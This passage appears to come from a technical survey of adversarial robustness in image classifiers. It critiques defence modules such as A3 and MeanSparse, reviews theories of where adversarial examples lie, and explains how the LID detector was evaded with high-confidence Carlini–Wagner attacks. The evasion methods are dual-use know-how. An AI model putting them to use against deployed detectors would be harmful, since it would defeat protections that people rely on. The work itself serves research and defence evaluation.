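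| HFDR | WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 51.69% | 53.76% | +2.07 |
| A3 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | +3.00 |
| A3 | WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 48.18% | 51.62% | +3.44 |
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 73.71% | 75.28% | +1.57 |
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 42.67% | 44.78% | +2.11 |
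| MeanSparse | Swin-L | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 59.56% | 62.12% | +2.56 |

The two channel-suppression methods, CAS and CIFS, made networks less robust. Under 20 steps of PGD, CAS appeared to add 0.9 points of accuracy and CIFS 2.2, but both reduced accuracy under AutoAttack. The same happened in all 18 combinations of dataset, backbone and training method that Gonçalves and colleagues tried. AutoAttack does not target the probe classifier in CIFS, so an attack that did could reduce accuracy further.

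The gains from FSR are small and inconsistent. It raised robust accuracy in both CIFAR-10 comparisons, but on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10, Gonçalves and colleagues measured a loss of 1.4 points, while Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of 0.7.

A3 improved on adversarial training in all 18 settings, by 0.9 to 4.3 points under AutoAttack, with an average of 2.3. Another module did better than A3 in two of the settings.

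These differences are larger than AutoAttack's usual error on adversarially trained networks. The stronger attack by Liu and colleagues lowered AutoAttack's figures by only another 0.1 points on average. But few of the defences they tested contained an extra module, which can weaken the evaluation in new ways.

### What A3 adds at test time

Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the A3 module and then switched the module off, which separates the effect of training with A3 from that of its rescaling.

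| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Under AutoAttack, about four fifths of the gain remains when the module is off, so most of the gain comes from training. The rescaling adds only 0.56 points under AutoAttack but appears to add 7.1 points under PGD.

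The most likely explanation is that the rescaling mostly disrupts PGD's usual loss, cross-entropy. On the network trained without A3, accuracy was 47.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 48.2% under an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, so the two attacks were about equally strong. With A3 on, accuracy was 57.0% under PGD and 52.3% under the Carlini–Wagner loss. In summarising their results, Gonçalves and colleagues mention a gain of 4.99 points under a PGD-based combination of simpler attacks, but the 3.00-point gain under AutoAttack is the better estimate.

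They checked for obfuscated gradients. Accuracy fell as the attack took more steps or had a larger budget, and AutoAttack's black-box component was weaker than its gradient attacks. Parametric noise injection passed similar checks and still failed, so these results are only mildly reassuring.

The paper reports no attack aimed at the module. A simple one would compute adversarial images with the module switched off, test them with it switched on, and add any that succeed to AutoAttack's successes. The mask formula also includes random draws. If these are still made at test time, an attack should average over them, but the paper describes no averaging.

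### Does MeanSparse hide gradients?

MeanSparse's output is constant inside the band, so its derivative there is zero. Backpropagation therefore gives the attacker no gradient for pushing a blocked activation out of the band, although a change to the image could push it out. At the edge of the band, the output jumps by ασ. The zero derivative and the jump resemble the features that made k-winners-take-all hard to attack with gradients, though on a much smaller scale.

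Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, and they ran two tests for this on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. One used Square Attack, which needs no gradients. At α = 0.2, MeanSparse raised accuracy under this attack from 57.4% to 60.3%. But Square Attack is much weaker than gradient attacks on this network. Under AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, accuracy was 49.1% without MeanSparse and 50.4% with it. The improvement against Square Attack therefore doesn't establish that MeanSparse would help against the strongest attack.

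The second test was an adaptive attack. It maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ Σᵢ ‖mᵢ ⊙ (zᵢ − zᵢ^δ)‖,

where zᵢ and zᵢ^δ are the activations entering the i-th MeanSparse rule before and after the attack, and mᵢ marks the ones that the rule blocks for the clean image. The second term discourages the attack from wasting effort on changes that the rule would remove. With this term, 50 steps of PGD lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 53.6%. The same attack left 51.6% without MeanSparse, so a gain of two points remained.

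This attack works around the blocked activations instead of moving them out of the band, and its first term still relies on the zero gradients. It also did worse than AutoAttack's ordinary versions of PGD, which had already reduced the defended network's accuracy to 50.4%. Its result therefore does not show how the network would fare against a strong adaptive attack.

BPDA would be a better test. An attacker could apply the real rule on the forward pass and treat it as the identity on the backward pass. This approximation is close because the rule never moves an activation by more than ασ. Another easy test would be to try the MeanSparse version on adversarial images that fool the original network, which has the same weights. Amini and colleagues report neither test.

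Some evidence suggests that the problem is limited. Gradient attacks still reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 without adversarial training to almost zero, so the flat bands do not stop these attacks outright. But a slight loss of gradient information could still produce a gain of one or two points. Applying the rule at a single activation function raised accuracy by at most about 0.2 points, and applying it at all 17 raised it by 1.25. Either a real benefit or an error in the gradient could accumulate over layers in this way.

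One result on ImageNet suggests that AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples. The Swin-L network with MeanSparse had an accuracy of 62.12% under AutoAttack but 61.78% under an ordinary 50-step PGD attack. Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack was clearly the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 59.56% compared with 61.42% under PGD. MeanSparse therefore improved this network's accuracy under PGD by only 0.36 points.

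In 2024, Amini and colleagues reported that MeanSparse would rank first in four RobustBench categories: the three in the table above and CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where accuracy rose from 84.97% to 87.28%. But RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 is the original WideResNet-94-16, so the leaderboard either omits the MeanSparse version or lists it with a figure lower than 75.28%. The other modules score below 55% on CIFAR-10, far from the top, largely because their designers used smaller networks and less training data.

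### Extra parameters or better training?

MeanSparse adds no learned parameters and does not change the weights, so its gain must come from something else. Among modules trained with the network, the number of added parameters also seems to matter little. A3 adds 0.27 million parameters to a ResNet-18 with 11.17 million. FTA2C, a later version of the recalibration idea, adds 10.71 million, which nearly doubles the network's size, but its gain under AutoAttack was only 1.1 points.

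Training matters more than the added modules. RiFT, which fine-tunes an adversarially trained network without adding a module, gained 1.9 points on the same ResNet-18, more than FSR or FTA2C. A3 also depends on its extra loss terms. Its gain fell from 3.0 points to 1.1 without the ranking loss, but was 2.5 when ordinary cross-entropy on the attenuated output replaced that loss. The ranking loss's comparison with amplified activations therefore accounts for only about half a point.

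The gain also depends on where the module is placed. In the third block of the ResNet-18, A3 gained only 0.5 points, and with modules in both the third and fourth blocks, robust accuracy fell to 36.9%, well below the network without A3. On the WideResNet-34-10, putting the module in the first block lowered robust accuracy from 48.2% to 42.6%. Gonçalves and colleagues compared positions on CIFAR-10, the dataset they also use for their main results, so choosing the best position may make the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new data.

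The strength of the baseline is a more serious problem. Gonçalves et al. and Zhang et al. each trained a plain WideResNet-34-10 adversarially and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Gonçalves and colleagues | 48.18% | 23.70% |
| The same with A3 | 51.62% | 27.68% |
| Adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues | 51.69% | 27.86% |

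On both datasets, the plain network of Zhang and colleagues slightly outperformed the network with A3. The choice of checkpoint may explain this, because robust accuracy often falls late in adversarial training as the network overfits to the training examples. Zhang and colleagues used a version of adversarial training that keeps the best network, judged on separate validation images. Gonçalves and colleagues describe 100 passes through the data and do not mention selecting a checkpoint.

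The pattern is similar for TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy. With TRADES and A3, the WideResNet-34-10 reached 51.41% on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues measured 53.01% for the published TRADES network, which has the same architecture but no added module, even with an attack stronger than AutoAttack. A3 may therefore partly make up for weak training. Adding it to a better-trained network would show how much of the gain remains.

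HFDR has passed a test of this kind. Zhang and colleagues added it to the stronger baseline, and robust accuracy still rose by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100. They also combined it with AWP, which improves adversarial training by perturbing the network's weights as well as its inputs. HFDR's gain on CIFAR-10 then shrank to 0.7 points (from 53.90% to 54.64%), while its gain on CIFAR-100 was 2.7. AWP alone had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 points, slightly more than HFDR alone.

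## Where do adversarial examples lie?

The defences described so far are meant to make the network give the right answer. A detector instead relies on adversarial examples lying somewhere that ordinary inputs do not. Researchers disagree about where that is, and their accounts have different consequences for a defender.

### Scattered pockets

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* compared its adversarial "pockets" to the rational numbers. Every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, yet a number drawn at random is practically never rational. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turned the comparison into a toy classifier that separates positive from negative numbers, labelling irrational numbers correctly and rational ones wrongly. The classifier makes no mistakes on randomly drawn numbers, even though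 each has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it.

Adversarial examples in pockets like these would be easy to defend against. A tiny random change to each input would almost certainly move an adversarial example out of its pocket and leave the classification of other inputs unchanged. Attacks would also rarely transfer, because two networks would be unlikely to share the same pockets.

But the paper that proposed the pockets also found that adversarial examples transfer between networks. On MNIST, images altered to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another, while random noise of a larger average size caused no errors. Tanay and Griffin add that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange pattern.

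### Broad subspaces

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions. If a network is nearly linear, any change that points even partly along the gradient raises the loss, so a large enough step in any such direction will cause a misclassification. They moved a handwritten 4 along the gradient-sign direction and recorded the network's ten logits at each step size ε. The logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε.

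Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the breadth of these regions by counting perpendicular directions that fool the network. Suppose that the loss has gradient g, that the attacker may make a change of ℓ2 length ε, and that the loss must rise by γ to change the answer. If the loss is linear, each successful direction must have a component of at least γ/ε along g. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these components cannot add up to more than ‖g‖², which limits the number of directions to

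k = ⌊(ε‖g‖ / γ)²⌋,

or to the number of inputs if that is smaller. An attacker can reach this limit by tilting every direction equally towards the gradient. If a step straight along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as necessary, there are 25 perpendicular directions that work. The paper's informal summary turns this relation upside down, but its lemma gives the formula above.

Real networks are not exactly linear, so Tramèr and colleagues tried each direction on the actual network and counted how many worked. They also tested the directions on a second network. Because separate directions might lead to separate pockets of adversarial examples, they tested random mixtures of the directions too. The table shows their averages for MNIST with changes of length 5.

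| Networks | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that also fool the second | Mixtures that fool the first | Mixtures that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The mixtures are good evidence against isolated pockets. The counts are harder to interpret because they depend on the perturbation budget. The budget here, a length of 5, is large. It is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.18, and the formula implies that halving it would reduce 44 directions to about 11. The counts also depend on the search method. When Tramèr and colleagues searched only the piece of input space on which the fully connected network is exactly linear, they found 2.58 directions on average.

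Broad adversarial regions also exist around larger images. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) searched for up to 100 perpendicular adversarial directions around each of 500 ImageNet photographs and found more than 50 for 30% of them. With an adversarially trained version of the same network and the larger perturbation budgets, about 80% of the photographs had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient, probably because the gradients were misleading. Most of the other photographs had at least 90 such directions.

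The most detailed measurements come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the smallest change that reached the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. They then repeated the search until they had 50 directions, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and for an ordinary network even the fiftieth change was hard to see. They also tried 100 random directions within the 50-dimensional subspace spanned by these directions for each image, and found that the boundary was usually close there too.

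They left out random directions that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values. For the ordinary network, this excluded up to 60% of them. The boundary may be much farther away in those directions. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

They also suggest that near-linearity is only part of the explanation. In a linear classifier, the shortest change that reaches a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so any direction at right angles to that change runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten classes, nine boundaries separate the true class from the others, so this kind of search would find at most nine directions. Finding 50 requires curved boundaries, which fits the bends that *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found along the attacker's direction.

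A broad region can still be almost impossible to find by random sampling. A random change to a CIFAR-10 image has only about √(50/3,072), or 13%, of its length in a given 50-dimensional subspace. Random sampling therefore rarely finds adversarial examples, as the pocket account held, although its explanation was wrong. A small random change is also unlikely to move an adversarial example out of such a region, unless the example lies close to the edge.

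### Why regions overlap between networks

Broad regions help explain transfer, because two large regions are more likely to overlap than two small ones. Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart different networks' boundaries lie. Along the adversarial direction on MNIST, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. Adversarially training the second network increased the gap to 0.63, but an attack of length 5 still passes both boundaries easily.

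Some of the overlap comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s a distance of 4 towards the average of the other class, without using any network. People could still read the digits, but accuracy at distinguishing 3s from 7s fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer, though, because two models share an adversarial region only if they rely on similar features. In another experiment, two central pixels in each image were changed to have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic classifier can use this pattern, but a linear one cannot. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, the quadratic one by flipping the signs of the two pixels, but neither attack worked on the other classifier.

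The adversarial regions of larger networks may overlap less than the MNIST results suggest. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of several image classifiers were almost perpendicular to each other for most images. The regions where these classifiers are wrong can still overlap farther from the image, but a detector trained on attacks against one network may not recognise attacks against another.

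### Off the manifold

A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. A sheet of paper hanging in a room is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, since two numbers specify any point on the sheet. The set of natural images resembles such a sheet. Most combinations of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image look like static, and only a thin set look like photographs. Changing the lighting or angle of a photograph moves it along the sheet, whereas adding static moves it off. One estimate is that the images in a single CIFAR-10 class lie on a manifold of about 20 dimensions.

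Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples lie just off this manifold, because the decision boundary passes close to it at a slant. Suppose that images have two features, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while x₂ carries no information and typically differs from zero by only 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ has a boundary 1 unit from every cat. A tilted classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 20x₂ is almost as accurate, because 20x₂ is typically about 0.2 in magnitude and would have to reach 1 to cause a mistake. But its boundary is only 1/√(1² + 20²), or about 0.05, units from a typical cat.

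The shortest attack on the tilted classifier hardly changes x₁ and moves x₂ by 0.05, five times its usual variation. A detector could therefore catch the attack by checking x₂, and a defence could undo it by resetting x₂ to zero, which makes this account the most encouraging one for a defender.

In experiments with linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin found that the tilt of the decision boundary depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. Strong regularisation brings the classifier closer to one that picks the class with the nearer average image, while weakening it lets the boundary tilt to fit the training data.

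They also challenge Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation. Adding inputs increases the attacker's effect on a weighted sum, but it also increases the sum itself in the same proportion. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the attack on a linear classifier still needed about the same change per pixel. In another test, the left half of every image was random noise and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier separated the two classes perfectly, and an attack had to turn the right half visibly grey to fool it. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

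Input dimension may still matter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples consistently become easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grows. It leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The enlarged digits do not settle the question, because interpolation adds many pixels but little detail.

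### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extend the idea to curved boundaries. They describe two phases of training. The boundary first moves close to the whole image manifold, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. They compare the boundary to a metal sheet hammered into shape with many light blows.

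In this model, an attacker needs to move an input only a short distance perpendicular to the manifold. This explains why the change looks like noise and not like the target class, since a perpendicular direction usually spreads it thinly over thousands of values.

The model could also explain a puzzling experiment from 2019. Researchers altered cat pictures until a network classified them as guacamole, and guacamole pictures until it classified them as cats. They then trained a new network on only the altered pictures, with the wrong labels, yet it classified many unaltered pictures correctly. In the dimpled model, the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves the cats down and the guacamole up, each by 2ε. The new network's boundary must pass above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamole, so it ends up roughly where the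 first boundary was. The researchers' explanation was that networks rely on patterns that predict the class but are easy to disturb, and both explanations can be true.

Shamir and colleagues observed the two phases directly in toy problems with two or three dimensions, and they report supporting experiments on real images. In their model, adversarial training deepens the dimples. Once the dimples are deep, the shortest route across the boundary runs partly along the manifold, so the attacker's changes begin to resemble the target class.

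*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) similarly conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt and keeps attacks closer to the manifold. If this is right, a detector that measures distance from the manifold would help least on an adversarially trained network. In measurements by Paiton and colleagues, adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, which is consistent with part of the conjecture.

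### How large is a class?

A newer account starts from the size of the region a network assigns to each class. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that a CIFAR-10 network gave some class a probability above 50% for 93.4% of pure-noise inputs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs for which a network gives a chosen class more than 90% probability. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network reached that confidence, and repeated this many times.

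They then measured how many directions the resulting images spread over, using the participation ratio

d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance in the j-th principal direction. If the variance is equal in three directions and zero in the rest, d is 3. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of the space that every image lies close to every class.

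Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower d and a longer distance from random noise to the class region. The most robust networks still had a d of about 250. For a few of their classes, such as dogs and horses, the images grown from noise were recognisable.

These two measurements are not fully independent. The starting noise already varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. If a small change is enough to make the network confident, the final images are still mostly that noise, so d will be high. The result shows how easily an ordinary network becomes confident about inputs that don't resemble any object. But it is a correlation across trained networks, so it cannot establish that the size of the region causes adversarial examples.

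### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If all adversarial examples lay off the manifold, moving every input back onto it would stop them. Defense-GAN relies on this idea and treats the output of its generative network G as the manifold. To find the adversarial examples among G's images mentioned earlier, Athalye and colleagues searched for an internal code z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

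where the second term rewards a wrong answer. They started from the code whose image was closest to the original digit x and took 50,000 gradient steps. The search always succeeded. The mean distortion, the ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixels, was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an unrestricted attack on the undefended network.

Restricting the attack to the generator's manifold therefore made the required change nearly one and a half times as large, but did not prevent the attack. The generator only approximates the set of real digits, so some of these images may lie slightly off the true manifold. Any practical defence has the same problem, because it must also use an approximation.

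A second test uses directions in which natural images hardly vary. Principal component analysis orders directions from most to least variation in the training images. An early detector relied on the finding that adversarial images have unusual coefficients on the last components. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the blank borders around the digits. Border pixels are almost always exactly zero in the original images, but attacks usually change them slightly. The last 74 of the 784 components, which mostly describe these pixels, account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance.

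Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference of this kind on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could avoid it by changing only the earlier components.

In the tilting account, the borders are an extreme case of low-variance directions, and removing such directions should make a network more robust. Carlini and Wagner tested this too. Fooling a fully connected MNIST network took nearly three times as large a change when the network received only the first 25 principal components as when it received all 784. But the restricted network was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, and restricting a convolutional network in the same way gave no benefit. Tilt along unused directions may explain much of the weakness of simple networks, but it explains less about the convolutional networks that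 people use for images.

### Which properties are general?

Being off the manifold and fooling a network are separate properties. The attack on Defense-GAN's generator produced wrong answers without leaving the generator's manifold. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) did the reverse. It distorted images so heavily that people would struggle to recognise them, but the network still gave them their original labels with nearly full confidence. A detector that measured distances between activations flagged all of these images until the attacker took the detector into account.

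Almost by definition, every adversarial example has a decision boundary between it and a nearby clean input. Closeness to a boundary gives a detector little to work with, because the clean input is close to the same boundary. The evidence also supports the existence of broad adversarial regions that random noise rarely hits, at least for the image classifiers that researchers have measured. The number of dimensions of these regions varies with the network, the budget and the search method.

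The features that would make detection easy are less general. Unusual principal components were specific to MNIST. Noise-like changes are typical of attacks on ordinary networks, but less so of attacks on adversarially trained ones. Leaving the manifold is often easiest for an attacker who has no reason to stay on it. Adversarial examples do not always occupy sparse parts of activation space. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% had a higher estimated density in the last hidden layer than the original image. Athalye and colleagues also question whether high local intrinsic dimensionality is a general feature, since it may be a by-product of certain attacks.

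## Does local intrinsic dimensionality reveal adversarial inputs?

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to have higher LID than clean ones and trained a detector on this difference. The detector did very well against the attacks they tried, but an attacker could evade it without knowing it existed.

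### From a ball's volume to a dimension

The growth of a ball's volume gives the dimension of the space it sits in. Doubling the radius of a flat disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a solid ball multiplies its volume by 8. In m dimensions, volume is proportional to rᵐ, so two radii and their volumes are enough to recover m:

V₂/V₁ = (r₂/r₁)ᵐ, and therefore m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

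This gives ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 for the disc and ln 8 / ln 2 = 3 for the ball.

For data, probability takes the place of volume. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the point x. Comparing F at r and at a slightly larger radius gives

LID(r) = lim ln( F((1+ε)r) / F(r) ) / ln(1+ε) = r · F′(r) / F(r), as ε goes to 0.

The LID of x is the limit of this expression as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) = c·rᵐ, the formula gives r · c·m·rᵐ⁻¹ / (c·rᵐ) = m, as it should. Data spread evenly over a sheet have a LID of 2, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. Real data are uneven, so their LID need not be a whole number.

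Nobody knows F for real images, so the detector estimates LID from the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours. If F grows as a power of r out to the distance r_k, the maximum-likelihood estimate of that power is

LID(x) ≈ −( (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹.

Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of the ratios of these distances to the largest are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, and the estimate, which is the negative reciprocal of the average, is about 1.7. If the distances are instead 3.0, 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0, the average is −0.132 and the estimate is about 7.6. Similar distances indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

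The estimate is noisy, with a standard deviation of roughly the true value divided by √k, where k is the number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours, that is about 22% of the true value. The absolute error therefore tends to be largest when the true value is high.

### Why adversarial inputs might have higher values

Ma and colleagues assumed that clean images lie on low-dimensional manifolds, so the LID of a clean image would be the dimension of its manifold. An attack can change every input value, so it can push the image off the manifold in any of many directions. They therefore expected the region around the resulting image to have a high dimension.

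The detector cannot measure the region around an adversarial image directly, because it uses only clean images as neighbours. Ma and colleagues argue that these neighbours will come from more than one manifold. Together they will span more dimensions than any single manifold does, which should raise the estimated dimensionality.

The estimate can also rise simply because an attack moves x off the manifold. Suppose that the four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 lie along a straight line through x. If an attack moves x a distance of 3 at right angles to the line, the distances become about 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5.0, and the estimate rises from 1.7 to 4.2. The neighbours still lie on a line, but the move has lengthened the short distances proportionally more than the long ones. A high estimate therefore doesn't show how many adversarial directions there are, because it may mean only that the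 input lies off the manifold.

LID can distinguish points that score the same on simpler measures. Ma and colleagues construct an example in which a normal point and an adversarial point have the same number of nearby neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same estimated density. The normal point has a LID of about 1.53 and the adversarial point about 4.36.

### How the detector works

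The detector needs a trained network and a set of clean images that the network classifies correctly. Training goes as follows.

1. Take a minibatch of 100 clean images.
2. Make an adversarial version of each image, and a noisy version with a random change of the same size.
3. Run all 300 images through the network and record the activations at every layer.
4. For each image and each layer, find the k nearest neighbours among the clean images in the minibatch and compute one LID estimate.
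5. After repeating this for all minibatches, train a logistic regression on the lists of estimates, with adversarial images as positives and both clean and noisy images as negatives.

The CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers, counting the input and operations such as pooling and dropout, so each image gets 26 numbers. The logistic regression weights each number and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the image is adversarial. A new input goes through the same calculation, with its neighbours drawn from a minibatch of clean training images.

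The noisy images are there to keep the detector from treating every disturbed image as an attack. On the CIFAR-10 network, clean and noisy images had similar LID values, while adversarial images stood out only in the last, fully connected layers, most clearly in the softmax output.

The neighbourhoods used to estimate local intrinsic dimensionality are less local than the name suggests. For CIFAR-10, an image's 20 nearest neighbours (k = 20) come from a minibatch of 100, which holds only about ten images of each class, so even a clean image must have neighbours from other classes. Ma and colleagues chose small minibatches to save computation, and found that minibatches of 1,000 improved detection.

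In the published algorithm, the minibatch also contains the clean original of every adversarial image, and the test images were processed the same way. A defender would not have those originals, so the tests may not match real use exactly.

### The original results

The table gives the AUC for CIFAR-10. The two middle columns are for detectors trained and tested on the same attack. One detector uses LID, and the other combines two older measures, kernel density and dropout uncertainty. The last column is for a LID detector trained only on the fast gradient attack.

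| Attack | Density and uncertainty | LID | LID, trained on fast gradient only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, one step | 70.40% | 82.38% | 82.38% |
| Iterative, stopping at the first success | 81.33% | 82.51% | 82.30% |
| Iterative, always 50 steps | 98.90% | 99.78% | 91.61% |
| JSMA, which changes two pixels at a time | 88.91% | 95.87% | 89.93% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.77% | 98.94% | 93.32% |

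LID also did better than the combined measures against all five attacks on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The size of the change to the image does not explain how well LID detected each attack. The one-step attack was the hardest to detect, even though it moved images by an average ℓ2 distance of 2.74, compared with 0.37 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Ma and colleagues took the last column as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. If so, a defender could train a detector on one attack that takes little compute and use it to catch others.

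They also tried an adaptive attack. It adds a LID term to the Carlini–Wagner objective and minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + α · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ(LID(x′)) ),

where the last term penalises a high LID in the layer just before the softmax. They ran it on 1,000 images from each dataset. Against a detector that used only that layer, it failed on 100% of the images for MNIST, 95.7% for CIFAR-10 and 97.2% for SVHN. Against the full detector, it failed every time. Ma and colleagues concluded that including LID in the attack does not make detection harder.

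### Why the failed attack was a warning

The adaptive attack had no distortion limit. It penalised large changes, but it could still have turned any image into a clean photograph of another class, which the detector would normally accept. Its failure rate of nearly 100% was therefore one of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

The images the attack produced either failed to fool the network or were still detected. Athalye and colleagues traced this failure to the choice of neighbours. The gradient of the LID term depends on the distances to the current k nearest neighbours. As the image moves, other clean images replace some of these neighbours, and the best direction changes. The estimate is continuous at each replacement, because the old and new neighbours are then equally far away, but its gradient jumps.

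They then dropped the LID term and ignored the detector. They used the Carlini–Wagner method to make adversarial images that the network misclassified with high confidence, while keeping the largest change to any value small. They tested these images on their own detector, trained on the fast gradient attack, and on one that Ma and colleagues had trained on Carlini–Wagner images.

With changes of up to 0.015, accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. The paper's summary table gives 5% accuracy for changes of up to 0.031. Allowing larger changes should not raise accuracy, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, but both accuracies are close to zero.

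Even an oblivious attacker could have made these images, so the detector failed the minimum requirement for a defence.

High-confidence images may go undetected because they lie well inside the wrong class's part of activation space, where their neighbours look like those of a clean image. Images just across the boundary are more likely to have a mixture of neighbours. This cannot be the full explanation, because the 50-step attack in the table above also tends to go well past the boundary, and the detector detected it easily.

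Ma and colleagues presented the LID detector as a proof of concept, not a complete defence. They noted that they had not tuned the attacks to be as strong as possible, and they left attack confidence to future work. They repeated to Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend LID as a defence. This answers part of the criticism, but they had also presented their own adaptive attack as evidence of robustness. The high-confidence images also undermine the use of LID as a description of adversarial regions, since these images are adversarial but the detector does not identify them as unusual.

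### Confidence levels and transferred attacks

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tried training on high-confidence images as a repair, using the networks that Ma and colleagues had released. The table shows results for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 at several values of its confidence parameter κ.

| κ | AUC, trained on the same κ | Attacks detected, trained on the same κ | Attacks detected, trained on all five κ |
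|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% | 44.58% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% | 43.05% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% | 42.67% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 43.31% | 43.69% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% | 41.65% |

Even when a detector was trained on the same attack and confidence level it was tested on, it missed more than half of the adversarial images at κ = 20 and above. Training on all five confidence levels together eliminated the good performance at low confidence and did not improve performance at the other levels. Lu and colleagues found this surprising because the mixed training set was five times as large. The detection rates are hard to interpret because the paper does not report false-positive rates, but the AUC also falls.

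The detector can also miss low-confidence adversarial images. EAD is a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which favours changing fewer values. At κ = 0, the detector caught 43% or 65% of EAD's images on CIFAR-10, depending on the rule used to select the attack's final image.

Lu and colleagues also made adversarial images on a different network and transferred them to the one with the detector. On MNIST, EAD images with κ = 40 reduced the target network's accuracy to 1.8%, and the detector caught 31% of them. On CIFAR-10, detection rates were between 1% and 23%. These rates overstate the detector's failure, because the CIFAR-10 network still classified between 69% and 96% of the transferred images correctly without any detector.

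### Does a detector trained on one attack recognise others?

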